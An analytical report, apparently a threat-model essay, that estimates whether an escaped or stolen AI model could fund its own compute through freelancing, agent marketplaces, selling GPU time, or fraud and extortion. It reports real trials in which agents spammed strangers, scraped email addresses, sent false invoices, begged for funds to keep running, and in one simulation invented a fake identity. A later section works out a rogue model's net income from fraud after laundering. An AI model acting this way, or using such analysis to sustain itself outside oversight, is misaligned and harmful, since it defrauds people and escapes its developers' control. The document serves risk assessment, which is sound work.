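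Upwork's management has acknowledged that AI is hurting contracts of $500 or less, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). Huxiu also cites the data company Vollna, which found that entry-level Upwork jobs fell from 106,485 to 75,268 in the first half of 2026. The lower figure is about 416 jobs a day across the whole platform. To pay for a single node with $50 jobs, an agent would need to win 8% to 12% of them every day. With $200 jobs, it would need 13 to 18 a day, or 3% to 4%. One agent might manage that, but ten nodes running similar agents could not all do so.

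Demand for larger jobs is holding up better. On Fiverr, the number of active buyers fell 21.9% in a year, but the number of clients completing projects worth $1,000 or more rose 13%. Chin and colleagues found that posted budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related jobs than for other jobs in the same category and month. But these jobs tend to combine tasks that clients used to buy separately, so an agent can do most of the tasks well and still fail the job.

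### What people earn on the same platforms

The 358 freelancers whom Mazeika and colleagues recruited had, on average, earned $23,364 on Upwork from 2,341 hours of work over 89 jobs, or about $10 an hour and $263 a job. These were established sellers, so the average account probably earns less. The projects in the index paid better, at about $21 an hour.

A freelancer's entire $23,364 would rent a B200 node for 13 to 18 days, or cover Sami's $30 a day for more than two years. At $10 an hour, a self-hosted model would have to do the paid work of about six to eight freelancers around the clock to cover its rent, which is equivalent to 23 to 32 people working forty-hour weeks. An agent that buys tokens could cover its costs with the income of one moderately successful freelancer.

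Reaching even that income takes time, because clients on the platform choose freelancers partly by track record. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA that followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, in the job categories most exposed to language models, a freelancer's profile, education, job history and ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired. The hourly rate became more useful, and demand shifted towards cheaper freelancers.

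That helps a seller with no history, though the change is modest and reviews still count. The newcomer's advantage also comes with a lower price. Entry-level posts fell from nearly 15% of Upwork's total in 2024 to under 9% in 2025, by Vollna's count. Among IT and networking jobs that involve AI, only about 4% are entry-level, and nearly 47% are for experts. Huxiu describes a $2,000 job in October for AI-made video whose client wanted to see past advertisements and their results, which an unsanctioned model would not have unless it invented them.

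### What many cheap sellers do to prices

The estimates so far assume that agents charge what human freelancers charge. But any agent that can do a job for much less than a person charges will have competitors that can do the same. Suppose an attempt costs $20 and half of all attempts succeed, so each accepted job costs the seller $40. If a person charges $200 for the job, an agent without such competitors could charge the same and make $160. A second agent running the same model could bid $150 and still make $110. The first could then bid $100, and both would have reason to keep undercutting each other until the price was close to $40, where they would only cover their costs.

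Mazeika and colleagues have a measure for what happens when buyers capture the whole saving. They call it "autoflation", the fall in the cost of completing all the projects if the buyer always uses the cheapest acceptable method:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest acceptable costs ÷ sum of human prices)

If no agent can do a job, its cheapest acceptable cost is the human price. Dollars earned, by contrast, counts every completed project at the price the human charged, as if the seller kept the entire saving. In a real market, the buyer and seller would split the saving, and the buyer's share should grow as more sellers offer the same abilities.

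The platforms already show signs of this. In the first quarter of 2026, Upwork clients started 90% more contracts for generative AI and creative production than a year earlier, but the average contract brought in 13% less. Revenue from basic AI tasks fell 28%. A 2025 study by the platform Freelancer found that projects involving generative AI attracted 1.88 times as many bids as ordinary ones. Most of those bidders are presumably people using AI, and they already have accounts and reviews.

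A stolen model would have higher costs than its competitors, so they could easily underbid it in such a market. It could charge more for jobs that only the best models can do, but if its developer sells access to the same model, any freelancer could offer the same quality, and clients could use the model directly. The stolen model would have an advantage only if it was not yet on sale.

One growing type of freelance job, repairing or finishing AI-generated work, is hard for cheap agents to take over because clients are paying people to fix what agents get wrong. Upwork reported in August that these jobs had risen 70% in a year.

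### An estimate of $2 million to $3 million a year

A much more optimistic estimate comes from a calculation published in early 2026, which its author turned into an online tool called *The Economic Anatomy of a Dangerous Autonomous Agent*. It starts from the length of a job, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR uses the term "50% time horizon" for the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. The calculation extends this to jobs of other lengths:

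chance of success = 0.5^((job length ÷ time horizon)^κ)

The exponent κ describes how the risk of failure changes as the agent works. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a constant risk (κ = 1), which makes the agent as likely to fail in the tenth hour as in the first. If κ is below 1, the risk falls over time. Gus Hamilton later analyzed METR's data and estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people, so the risk falls for both, but more steeply for people. The calculation uses 0.7.

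An agent takes 80 steps for each hour of human work, at 22 cents a step. It keeps trying until it succeeds, so the cost of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance of success. The results below are for a time horizon of five hours and a human wage of $150 an hour.

| Job length | Chance of success | Agent's cost per success | Human's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 79.9% | $22 | $150 |
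| 8 hours | 38.2% | $369 | $1,200 |
| 24 hours | 12.5% | $3,375 | $3,600 |
| 40 hours | 5.1% | $13,744 | $6,000 |

The agent's cost rises faster than the job's length because longer jobs need more attempts as well as more steps. Cheaper tokens reduce the cost at every length, but a longer time horizon helps much more on long jobs. These costs exclude checking, which a person would do at $150 an hour. If checking each attempt takes a fifth of the job's length, it costs more than running the agent. With a time horizon of 40 hours, a 40-hour job then costs $3,808 per success, including $2,400 for checking, which is still well below the $6,000 a person would cost.

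An agent working without human help has no person to check its work, so the calculation pairs it with an AI checker. Both have a time horizon of 40 hours, and they sell 40-hour jobs at $6,000 each. Half the attempts succeed. An independent checker could catch 90% of failures, but the calculation halves that to 45% because two AIs tend to miss the same things. Out of 100 attempts, 50 are good, the checker stops 22 or 23 of the bad ones, and the pair delivers about 77. About 64% of those are good, and each delivery costs about $1,000 to produce. With nine regular clients, the pair makes $237,000 a month, or about $2.8 million a year.

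The Center for AI Safety's results with an AI judge partly test the second half of the pair. The judge approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, it approved 18.8% and the humans accepted 8.33%. It therefore caught roughly 80% to 89% of the failures, far more than the 45% in the calculation. Yet at most 35% of the GPT-5.5 work it approved was good, and 44% of the Opus 4.8 work, because most of the projects were failures. A checker is therefore most useful to an agent that already does good work. The judge could also compare each project with the professional's version, which a seller would not have.

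The sales figures are harder to believe. The pair earns $3,923 per delivery, so it would need about 60 deliveries a month to earn $237,000, or nearly seven per client. Each client would have to commission $40,000 of work a month from a seller whose deliveries were bad more than a third of the time. Almost every client would receive at least one bad delivery each month. The calculation assumes that 30% of clients who notice a bad delivery will leave, so the pair would have to find two or three new clients of this size every month.

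Its income also seems to include payment for bad work. Profit plus cost is $4,926 per delivery, or 82% of the full price, but only 64% of deliveries are good, so clients must be paying for about half of the bad ones. If they paid only for good deliveries, the profit per delivery would fall to about $2,900.

Most of that profit depends on the wage of $150 an hour. At the $21 an hour that professionals earned on the index's projects, a 40-hour job would pay about $830, less than the $1,000 it costs the pair to deliver it. Cheaper tokens would make the business profitable at that wage, but it would no longer earn millions. An average step on the open-weight model Kimi K3 costs just under seven cents at late-2026 prices, which would bring the cost per delivery down to about $310. If clients paid $830 for good work and nothing for bad, the pair would make about $230 per delivery. Sixty deliveries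 a month would bring in about $165,000 a year, and four a month would cover Sami's level of spending.

At the same $830 per delivery, a self-hosted model would need about 75 to 103 deliveries a month just to cover a node's rent. At $6,000 per delivery, it would need 10 to 14. Whether a stolen model could support itself by freelancing depends heavily on whether it could sell to businesses at professional rates, and an anonymous seller with no references would struggle to do that.

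### Whether agents can do week-long jobs yet

The calculation's dates now look too late. It assumed a time horizon of five hours in February 2026 that doubles every seven months, reaching ten hours in September 2026 and 40 in November 2027. But in March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a doubling time of 131 days since 2023. At that rate, 12 hours in early March would become 40 hours by mid-October 2026, more than a year earlier than in the calculation, and about 50 by early December.

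That extrapolation starts from a very uncertain estimate. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time barely changed under different treatments of the human data, but that errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's November results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describe these capabilities in their title as "getting harder to measure".

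The formula may also have the wrong shape, because a single smooth curve misses a nearly flat stretch in how difficulty rises with task length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range.

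The larger doubt is whether a horizon measured on software tests carries over to paid work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's data with figures on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, the projected lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Dividing a 50-hour horizon by 33 leaves about an hour and a half, and the formula then gives a 40-hour job roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. The conversion is crude because Naam's ratio applies to 80% success and to research work, but it shows that the pair's income depends heavily on the horizon.

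How long a freelance project takes a person may not predict whether an agent can do it. The Center for AI Safety grouped the index's projects by length and found that agents did no worse on the longer ones. Agents still couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or play-testing a game, but they finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours. If that pattern holds, a longer time horizon won't by itself enable agents to complete week-long contracts, and an agent may be as likely to succeed at a well-chosen $2,000 job as at a $50 one.

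### Setting up the business

Before the pair can sell anything, it needs an online presence, a way to receive payment and clients. The calculation treats getting all three as a single 160-hour plan and applies the same formula.

| Time horizon | Chance in one attempt | Chance in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0.8% | 7.7% |
| 20 hours | 5.1% | 40.9% |
| 40 hours | 16.1% | 82.6% |
| 80 hours | 32.4% | 98.0% |

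An agent with a 50-hour time horizon would have about a one-in-five chance of succeeding on a single attempt. But the 160-hour task length is a guess, and setting up a freelance account is not much like the software tasks behind the formula. Much of the time is spent waiting for other people to reply, which an agent can't shorten by working faster.

The last column also assumes that the ten attempts are independent. An agent that fails because it misread an instruction may well do better next time, but if it fails because a platform requires proof of a legal identity, or because nobody hires a seller without reviews, later attempts are likely to fail for the same reason.

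Each attempt costs money before it earns any. A 160-hour plan takes 12,800 steps, which would cost about $2,800 at the calculation's 22 cents a step, or $860 at Kimi K3's late-2026 price. Sami reportedly started with $600, which would not have covered one attempt at either price.

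## What happened when AI agents were given real money and told to make more?

Several groups have set up a business for an agent, giving it money, a computer and working accounts. They then told it to earn money and watched what it did.

### Two trials by Bottleneck Labs

Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a trial of one agent built on an OpenAI model. The agent received an existing iPhone app with 61 users, a Mac, an email address, $350 and unlimited tokens, and had 24 hours to grow the business as much as possible. It made no sales. It finished with 66 users and $250.50, having spent $99.50 on a service that recruits people to test apps. It set up the order to give testers an incentive to pay for the app, in effect paying people to become customers.

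Bottleneck Labs puts the loss at $447, though the agent's balances fell by only $99.50. The remaining $347.50 was presumably the cost of running the model. If so, running it for one day cost about as much as the agent had been given to invest.

The second trial, in August 2026, involved seven leading models. Bottleneck Labs gave each one $300, a Mac, a bank account, an email address and an account with Stripe, a company that processes card payments. This time there was no existing business. The agents had 72 hours to make as much money as they could, and had to think of something to sell. Together they spent $360 of their $2,100, while Bottleneck Labs paid about $2,800 for their inference. They earned nothing from anyone else. (One agent paid itself $5.)

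Inference cost about $133 per agent per day, averaged over seven agents and three days. At that rate, an agent paying for its own inference from its $300 would have run out of money early on the third day. A busy agent would have cost more, because the average includes two runs that Bottleneck Labs stopped early and many hours when agents were idle.

The agents would have lost money even with cheaper tokens, because they had no income. At Kimi K3's price of just under seven cents a step, their 27,053 tool calls would have cost about $1,800, or $87 per agent per day.

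### Why nobody bought

The agents easily thought of services to sell. One offered to rewrite résumés, another to check code for faults, and a third to repair a company's web page within 48 hours. But hardly anyone saw the offers. Across all seven businesses, paid advertisements appeared 76 times and 11 genuine visitors arrived. Even if one visitor in twenty normally bought something, 11 visitors would produce no sale more than half the time. The trial is therefore weak evidence about whether the services were any good, although one developer who accepted a free code check posted that it was useful.

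The agent with the iPhone app had the same difficulty. It could not post on Reddit or Product Hunt, a site for announcing new products, and login errors prevented it from advertising through Apple or Meta. It then wrote to the founder of a patients' support group, who allowed it to mention the app on the group's forum. A bot check stopped it there too, so the founder posted the message himself. In the last 12 hours, the agent changed the app's price six times and ended up giving it away.

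Email was the only channel that nearly always worked at first, and the agents overused it. In the second trial they sent 2,797 messages. An agent running on Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from a programmers' forum, and one recipient complained publicly of getting three emails a day. Another, running on Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that its provider cut it off, and so did a second provider it had paid for. It then sent 50 invoices, for $49 to $599 each, to people who had ordered nothing. The Grok agent did the same on a smaller scale, and their invoices totaled $12,431. Bottleneck Labs stopped both runs and cancelled every invoice, so nobody knows whether any recipient would have paid.

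Almost every agent also spent most of its time idle, one of them for more than 40 hours straight. Waiting can make sense for an agent that pays for each step, since even checking an empty inbox costs money, but it serves no purpose when the agent has no customers and no advertisements running.

An agent that emailed the security expert Bruce Schneier described similar obstacles. According to the email, published in Schneier's *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the agent had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. Tests for bots kept it off some sites. Others rejected its traffic because it came from a data centre, or removed its posts because its account was too new. Payment services and freelance platforms would have taken two days to release any earnings. The story is hard to check, and Schneier accepted that a person might have written the email.

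### What longer trials earned

Three days is very little time to find a first customer, so longer trials should be fairer. *A business with nobody at the desk*, by Running Unattended, describes an agent that has $100 and 60 days to earn $10,000. A person opened its accounts, and its rules forbid spam, fake reviews and pretending to be human. The agent sells a $39 guide to running an agent the way it runs itself, and would need to sell 257 copies to reach its target from that product alone. By the end of the second day it had sold none, and 24 people had visited the site that day. With that much traffic each day, nearly one visitor in five would have to buy. Another AI that the agent came across, which sells similar kits, still reported no revenue after about 200 days.

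The agent in *Can an AI agent pay for itself?* ran for a month and earned $1.11. Its operator estimates that its server cost $10 a day, or about $300 over the month, 270 times its income. The operator's own figure of 125 times is too low for a full month. The agent entered 50 competitions for small cash rewards, had no entry rejected and came first twice, once against 128 people, so the quality of its work does not explain the shortfall. It also put 12 small web programs on a marketplace, where they attracted no users.

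*Day 10*, by Operation Talon, reports that in ten days the agent produced 25 products and more than 160 posts on X, and one customer bought a $29 guide. The buyer found the guide on a marketplace without any promotion, and the agent concluded that more products would mean more chances of a sale.

| Trial | Length | Starting money | Outside income | Known running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck Labs, one agent | 1 day | $350 | $0 | About $350 a day, if the unexplained loss is inference |
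| Bottleneck Labs, seven agents | 3 days | $300 each | $0 | About $133 a day each |
| Operation Talon | 10 days | Not stated | $29 | Not stated |
| *Can an AI agent pay for itself?* | About a month | $21.50 | $1.11 | About $10 a day |
| Sami, the freelancing agent | 79 days | $600 | $50 | About $30 a day |

Operation Talon has the best daily income in the table, at $2.90. That is a tenth of what Sami spent on inference.

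### Shops that came with customers

In Project Vend, a trial by Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent did not have to find buyers. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. Its assets fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. Staff talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it paid. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that newer models, with better tools for tracking costs, had mostly stopped having weeks with losses.

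Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a year. In early 2026 Anthropic's Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000, a gain of roughly $21 a day. That would pay for the server in the month-long trial, but not for Sami's inference. Later models have probably done better.

Agents have evidently improved at pricing and stock control. But neither shop had to attract the attention of strangers, which the agents in the other trials failed to do. The office shop had hungry employees nearby, and the simulation generated demand for the other shop.

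### The agents that emailed strangers for work

In August and September 2026, AI agents emailed journalists, lawyers and academics to ask for money. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who writes about AI consciousness, counted about 40 in a week, most of them asking for a donation or payment for a job. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are now emailing researchers on their own*, another agent asked the philosopher Toby Ord to help pay for its continued existence.

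Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, traced the emails to iLands, a platform where people create agents and give them the means to act online. The agents had not escaped from anyone. The platform's founder, Kaixin Tang, apologised to Sebo and said that a review had found no instruction from the platform and no person directing the emails. That may be true of each email, but users had created the agents, and the company had designed a system in which an agent stops when its balance reaches zero.

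The balance is in credits that iLands calls tokens, which are different from the tokens of text that a model processes. According to a post by Tang, reproduced in Smith (2026), a thousand credits stand for about $1 of computing, new agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 credits, and the average agent spends 230 a day. At that rate, an agent costs about 23 cents a day to run, and its starting balance lasts between 13 and 43 days. An agent that runs out goes into "Deep Rest", and more credits can wake it.

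At the time, only 173 of more than 27,000 agents were in Deep Rest. Many of the others were probably still using up their starting credits rather than earning a living, since Tang also wrote that the company was covering much of the cost. At Kimi K3's price, 23 cents buys three or four average steps of agent work, so most agents must have been idle for most of the day or running on something much cheaper.

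The agents' offers were modest. Koebler received an offer to fact-check an article for $20, and Tedium received more than a dozen offers in three days to do research for around $25. Few people accepted. One agent that wrote to Tangermann had been trying for two weeks to earn its first $20 outside the platform, and its advertised service had received no orders in 26 days. One publication had turned it away, and another did not accept writing by AI.

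### Paid work that agents did find

Some agents did find customers. By late October, iLands was advertising its agents' successes on its home page. One agent had a $105 contract to make a business easier to find online, and another had licensed two songs for $100. Two others had earned $25 each, one for a history of a railway tunnel and the other for playing bass on someone's song. A fifth had sold a game adventure for $20, above its $13 asking price. These are a company's claims about its own product, but at least one buyer has independently described a sale. Bronsdon paid an agent $8 for an essay and published it, along with an account of how he commissioned it.

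At 23 cents a day, the $105 contract would keep an average agent running for 15 months, and Bronsdon's $8 would keep it running for five weeks. An agent that does very little can therefore cover its costs with an occasional odd job. Bronsdon's agent estimated that its own spending was higher, at a few hundred to a few thousand credits a day, so its $8 might have lasted from a few days to a few weeks.

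One lucky agent can pay for its own computing, but the whole group cannot. iLands had 77,508 active agents in October. If each still spent 23 cents a day, together they used about $17,800 of computing daily, and the $275 from the five sales would have covered about 22 minutes of it. The home page shows only a selection of agents, so the true income was no doubt higher. But to cover their costs with $25 jobs, the agents would have needed more than 700 jobs a day, and all of Upwork had only about 416 entry-level jobs a day.

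Some of the income also depended on novelty. Bronsdon wanted to read about the life of an agent, and people who already get dozens of emails from agents are unlikely to pay for another. The tunnel history and the website contract are better evidence that an agent could keep earning, because a client might buy that work no matter who did it.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI agents raised $2,000 for EA charities*, describes agents that collected about that much in donations. Its writer guesses that the agents used resources worth more than they raised. The donors were supporting charities, and might have given less to cover the agents' own server bills.

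### What agents buy from one another

An agent that cannot attract human customers might sell to other agents, which do not reject a seller for being a machine. Several marketplaces exist for this. Typically, a seller publishes a small service, such as a data lookup, and other programs pay a few cents per use.

AgentMarketIndex's *Where AI agent services actually make money* listed 209,021 such services on 2 December 2026, of which 96,056 showed some use. It valued that use over the previous 30 days at $74,931, an average of 78 cents per used service. Three services accounted for about 75% of the total, and the other used services averaged 19 cents.

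Even these figures may be too generous. The index calculates value in this way:

value = number of calls × list price

A call is one use of the service, as counted by the provider's own system. The formula treats every call as a sale at full price, even if nobody paid, so free trials, failed requests and an owner's own tests could all add to the total. AgentMarketIndex warns that the result is not settled revenue, meaning money that sellers have received. It counts payments separately and recorded 461,512 in the last week of November, but it gives no dollar amount for them. One service made roughly 70% of those payments, and the index notes that a service making payments of a few cents each can dominate the count.

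Even if every call had earned its full price, the whole market would have taken in about $2,500 a day, less than the rent of two B200 nodes. A self-hosted model that needed one node would have had to earn between half and three quarters of that to cover the node's rent.

The number of sellers also seems to be growing faster than the money. The operator of the month-long trial counted 15,155 listings on the x402 payment network in August, with an average turnover of $2.11 a month. In December the index showed 134,100 listings on the same network. Even if all $74,931 had gone to these listings, they would have averaged 56 cents each. The two counts use different methods, so the size of the drop in average turnover is uncertain, but new sellers do not appear to be bringing customers with them. On another marketplace, *Can an AI agent pay for itself?* found 290 agents selling and no contracts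 in the site's history.

A marketplace open to any agent can still be of little use to one without money. The agent that wrote to Schneier had found a marketplace that accepted it immediately without requiring identification, but it couldn't afford the only task that would have paid quickly enough. That task required a $13.27 stake for a $10.50 prize, and the agent had less than $5.

A more basic limit is that agents don't become richer as a group by paying each other, since the seller's income is the buyer's expense. Each still has to pay a host for tokens or rent GPUs. Unsanctioned models could specialise and trade with each other indefinitely, but the money for their computing would have to come from people, companies or agents with a sponsor.

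### Selling spare computing

Without new skills, a self-hosted model can sell only tokens, which its GPUs could generate for other users when otherwise idle. The question is whether an hour of GPU time earns more than it costs.

Tunguz's *The GPU Revenue Ladder* compares several figures for hourly revenue per GPU. DeepSeek calculates that a GPU could bring in at most $38 an hour from selling tokens. In October, a B200 rented for $8.77 an hour on the spot market, where buyers pay the current price without a long contract. Tunguz estimates from SpaceX's accounts that the company, which sells computing on a very large scale, took in $2.44 per GPU-hour in the third quarter.

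| Revenue per GPU-hour | Result after $8.77 rent | Result for a node of eight, per day |
|---|---|---|
| $38.00 (DeepSeek's theoretical maximum) | Gain of $29.23 | Gain of about $5,600 |
| $8.77 (break-even) | $0 | $0 |
| $2.44 (SpaceX's actual revenue) | Loss of $6.33 | Loss of about $1,200 |

The top row assumes that the GPU is always busy serving outside customers who pay the full list price for everything it produces. A seller that met all the other conditions would need to fill about 23% of its capacity to cover the rent. This may be harder than it sounds, because DeepSeek's estimate also relies on its own software, prices and reputation, and the companies in the comparison may not be using the same chips.

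The result is worse for DeepSeek V4-Pro. At a rent of $8.77, and with each session getting 75 tokens a second, a tenant would pay about 31 cents per million tokens on a B200 that was always busy, and 62 cents on one that was busy half the time. A large host that owns its chips pays much less, so it could easily undercut the tenant.

The model would also need customers, and programmers who buy tokens already have many established hosts to choose from. A stolen closed model could offer something those hosts do not. But anyone selling it openly would reveal its location to the developer, who could recognise its output and has a strong reason to look for it.

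A model could still reduce its bill by selling spare capacity. Rent is due even when the node sits idle, so each token sold at almost any price helps cover it. A model that covered half its rent by freelancing could make up part of the rest this way, and a host with no customers of its own might be willing to resell the tokens at a discount. None of the agents in these trials tried this, since none had a GPU to share.

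### How the rules of the trials affect the results

The results of all these trials are too favourable in that the agents had help an unsanctioned model would lack. People opened the bank and Stripe accounts, which a model without a legal identity would have serious difficulty doing. Bottleneck Labs also paid for its agents' tokens, so they could continue through three days without progress, when an agent with $300 and no sponsor would have had to stop.

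The short time limits, by contrast, made it harder for the agents to earn money. A new seller needs days or weeks to build up reviews and regular customers, and some payment services would not have released the money before the shortest trials ended. But Sami earned only $50 in 79 days, so time alone does not explain the low income.

Rules against deception also lower an agent's earnings, by an amount nobody has measured. Running Unattended's agent tells its customers that it is an AI. The agent that wrote to Schneier also disclosed this, and complained that websites blocked it just as they would block a bot that hid it. An unsanctioned model might pose as a person. Chopra's *Asking agents to make money to survive* tested something close to this in a simulated internet, with no real money. Chopra told two agents that they would "die" if they ran out of tokens and that $100 would buy a million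 more, about 200 times Kimi K3's market price. The agent with 10,000 tokens refused to cheat, while the one with a million invented a name, an address and a work history for a job site. Neither earned anything, though the second was still waiting for replies when it reached the 50-turn limit. Both suspected that the world was not real.

Bottleneck Labs' second trial supports the same conclusion. Its instructions did not ban spam or false billing, and two agents tried both but made no sales before the company intervened. This is weak evidence that dishonest methods don't make money, because the company intervened just as the invoices went out.

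Published accounts may also be unrepresentative. People whose agents make a profit have a good reason to keep quiet, since publicity could attract competitors, while agents that beg or send false invoices make better stories. But people who sell guides to running agents have an incentive to publicize sales, because the reports help advertise their guides.

Finally, the trials were small and used models that their developers have since replaced. If each of Bottleneck Labs' seven agents had had a one-in-three chance of making a sale, all seven would still have failed about 6% of the time, so the true chance could be well above zero. But each three-day run used about $400 of inference. If only one run in three made a sale, that run would have to bring in about $1,200 to pay for all three.

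## How much could fraud and extortion bring in?

Two of the agents in Bottleneck Labs' second trial sent false invoices, but the company cancelled the invoices before anyone could pay. How much an AI agent could earn from fraud on its own is therefore unknown. The nearest guide is what human criminals earn, but their victims' losses are much better documented than their profits.

### What victims lose and what criminals receive

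The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports from victims of online crime, most of them American. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts about a million complaints and $20.9 billion in losses, 26% more than the year before. Investment fraud, mostly involving cryptocurrency, caused the largest losses, followed by business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague, supplier or lawyer to divert a payment. The table shows these and four other categories, with the average loss per complaint.

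| Crime | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| Fake technical or customer support | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |
| Extortion, excluding ransomware | 89,129 | $122 million | $1,400 |
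| Ransomware | 3,611 | $32 million | $9,000 |

The FBI's figure for ransomware, software that locks an organisation's files until it pays, is far too low. The FBI itself warns that some victims report no loss at all. The analysis firm Chainalysis instead traces ransom payments through the public ledgers that record cryptocurrency transfers. Its *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* puts worldwide payments at $820 million in 2025, about 25 times the FBI's total. Chainalysis expects its estimate to approach or pass $900 million as it identifies more payments.

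Scams bring in much more. Chainalysis' head of cyber threat intelligence told a US Senate committee that scammers received at least $14 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025 (Burns Koven 2026, *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*). The firm expected the total to exceed $17 billion as it identified more scams.

Ransom payments have been falling while scam losses grow. According to the Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026), payments reported to the US Treasury rose 77% to $1.1 billion in 2023, then fell in 2024. Chainalysis found that payments fell another 8% in 2025 and that only 28% of victims paid, although attackers claimed 50% more victims than the year before.

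### From a loss to an income

A criminal's income is what remains of the victim's loss after several deductions. In *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), Anderson and colleagues separated criminals' revenue from victims' losses and from the cost of defence. They estimated that the botnet (a network of hijacked computers) behind a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion to prevent spam. At late-2026 rents, $2.7 million would pay for four or five nodes for a year. Their 2019 update added business email compromise and cryptocurrency crime as significant new categories.

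The first deduction is money that banks freeze or return. In 2025 an FBI team tried to stop 3,900 fraudulent transfers worth $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million (58%). The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* puts the rate at 61% for transfers within the United States, which implies about 52% for international ones. But the team handled fewer than one complaint in 250, and the frozen money equals only 3.3% of all reported losses. A fraudster's chance of losing the money therefore depends heavily on how soon the victim notices.

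Stolen money often passes through a money mule, someone whose account receives it and sends it on. Mules may not know the money is stolen. In one case from the FBI's report, an elderly house buyer in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to an account whose owner, the victim of another scam, had been told to forward $1 million to Hong Kong. The FBI got the account frozen. The next month an Oregon city government sent more than $6 million to the same account, and the city's bank recalled the transfer. The two thefts totaled over $7.3 million, but the thieves may have received almost nothing.

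Criminals also pay launderers to hide the money's origin and partners to supply accounts, software or victims' details. Failed attempts cost money too. The example below applies these deductions to a reported loss of $100,000, somewhat less than the average for business email compromise. The recovery rates in the outer columns come from the FBI's figures, and every other rate is an assumption. The example leaves out wages because a model would do the work itself and pay for inference instead.

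| Step | Poor case | Middle case | Good case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported loss | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Frozen or returned | 58% | 20% | 3% |
| Received | $42,000 | $80,000 | $97,000 |
| Mules and laundering | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Left after laundering | $25,200 | $60,000 | $87,300 |
| Partners' share | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Left after partners | $12,600 | $42,000 | $78,570 |
| Tools and failed attempts | $10,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 |
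| Net income before inference | $2,600 | $37,000 | $76,570 |

The outer columns assume that everything goes badly or everything goes well, so most results should fall between them. A B200 node costs $1,330 to $1,830 a day. One such theft would pay for three or four weeks of use in the middle case, six to eight weeks in the good case, and at most two days in the poor case.

A criminal paid directly in cryptocurrency would start from the third row and keep 6% of the money as net income in the poor case, 46% in the middle case and 79% in the good case. These shares can be applied to Chainalysis' figures, which measure what criminals received rather than what victims reported losing.

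### What researchers found about criminals' earnings

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) provided the first good measurement of what an online crime earns. It tested how often spam emails lead to a sale. The researchers redirected a small part of the traffic from Storm, a large botnet, to a harmless copy of an online pharmacy and counted the visitors who tried to buy something. Nearly 350 million emails led to 28 attempted purchases worth $2,732 in total, or one attempt for every 12.5 million emails.

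Kanich and colleagues estimated that the whole campaign took in around $7,000 a day, far less than the millions of dollars a day that a widely quoted claim had attributed to Storm's spam. They also found that sending the emails in their study would have cost more than $25,000 at the prices spammers then quoted, about ten times what those emails brought in. Only someone who already controlled the botnet could therefore have made a profit.

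Fraudsters now take much more from each victim. A pharmacy order in the experiment was worth about $100, while the average complaint of investment fraud in 2025 involved more than $100,000. The 2008 conversion rate is therefore a poor guide to present income, but the calculation still applies, because a fraud with large payments can lose money if attracting each victim costs more than the victim pays.

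Criminals also cheat one another. In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), Herley and Florêncio examined chat channels where people traded stolen account details for pennies on the dollar. They argued that the details sold so cheaply because they were hard to turn into money and because buyers could not tell good ones from bad. So many sellers were cheats that buyers would pay only a low price, which drove away sellers with anything valuable. Economists call this a "lemon market", after the slang for a bad used car.

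Groups whose members trust one another avoid most of that loss. Herley and Florêncio concluded that a smaller number of organised gangs come out ahead, according to Dark Reading's *Cybercrime Riches Are Hard To Come By*. A newly escaped model would have no such allies, so it would begin in the open market, where newcomers earn little and other criminals try to rob them.

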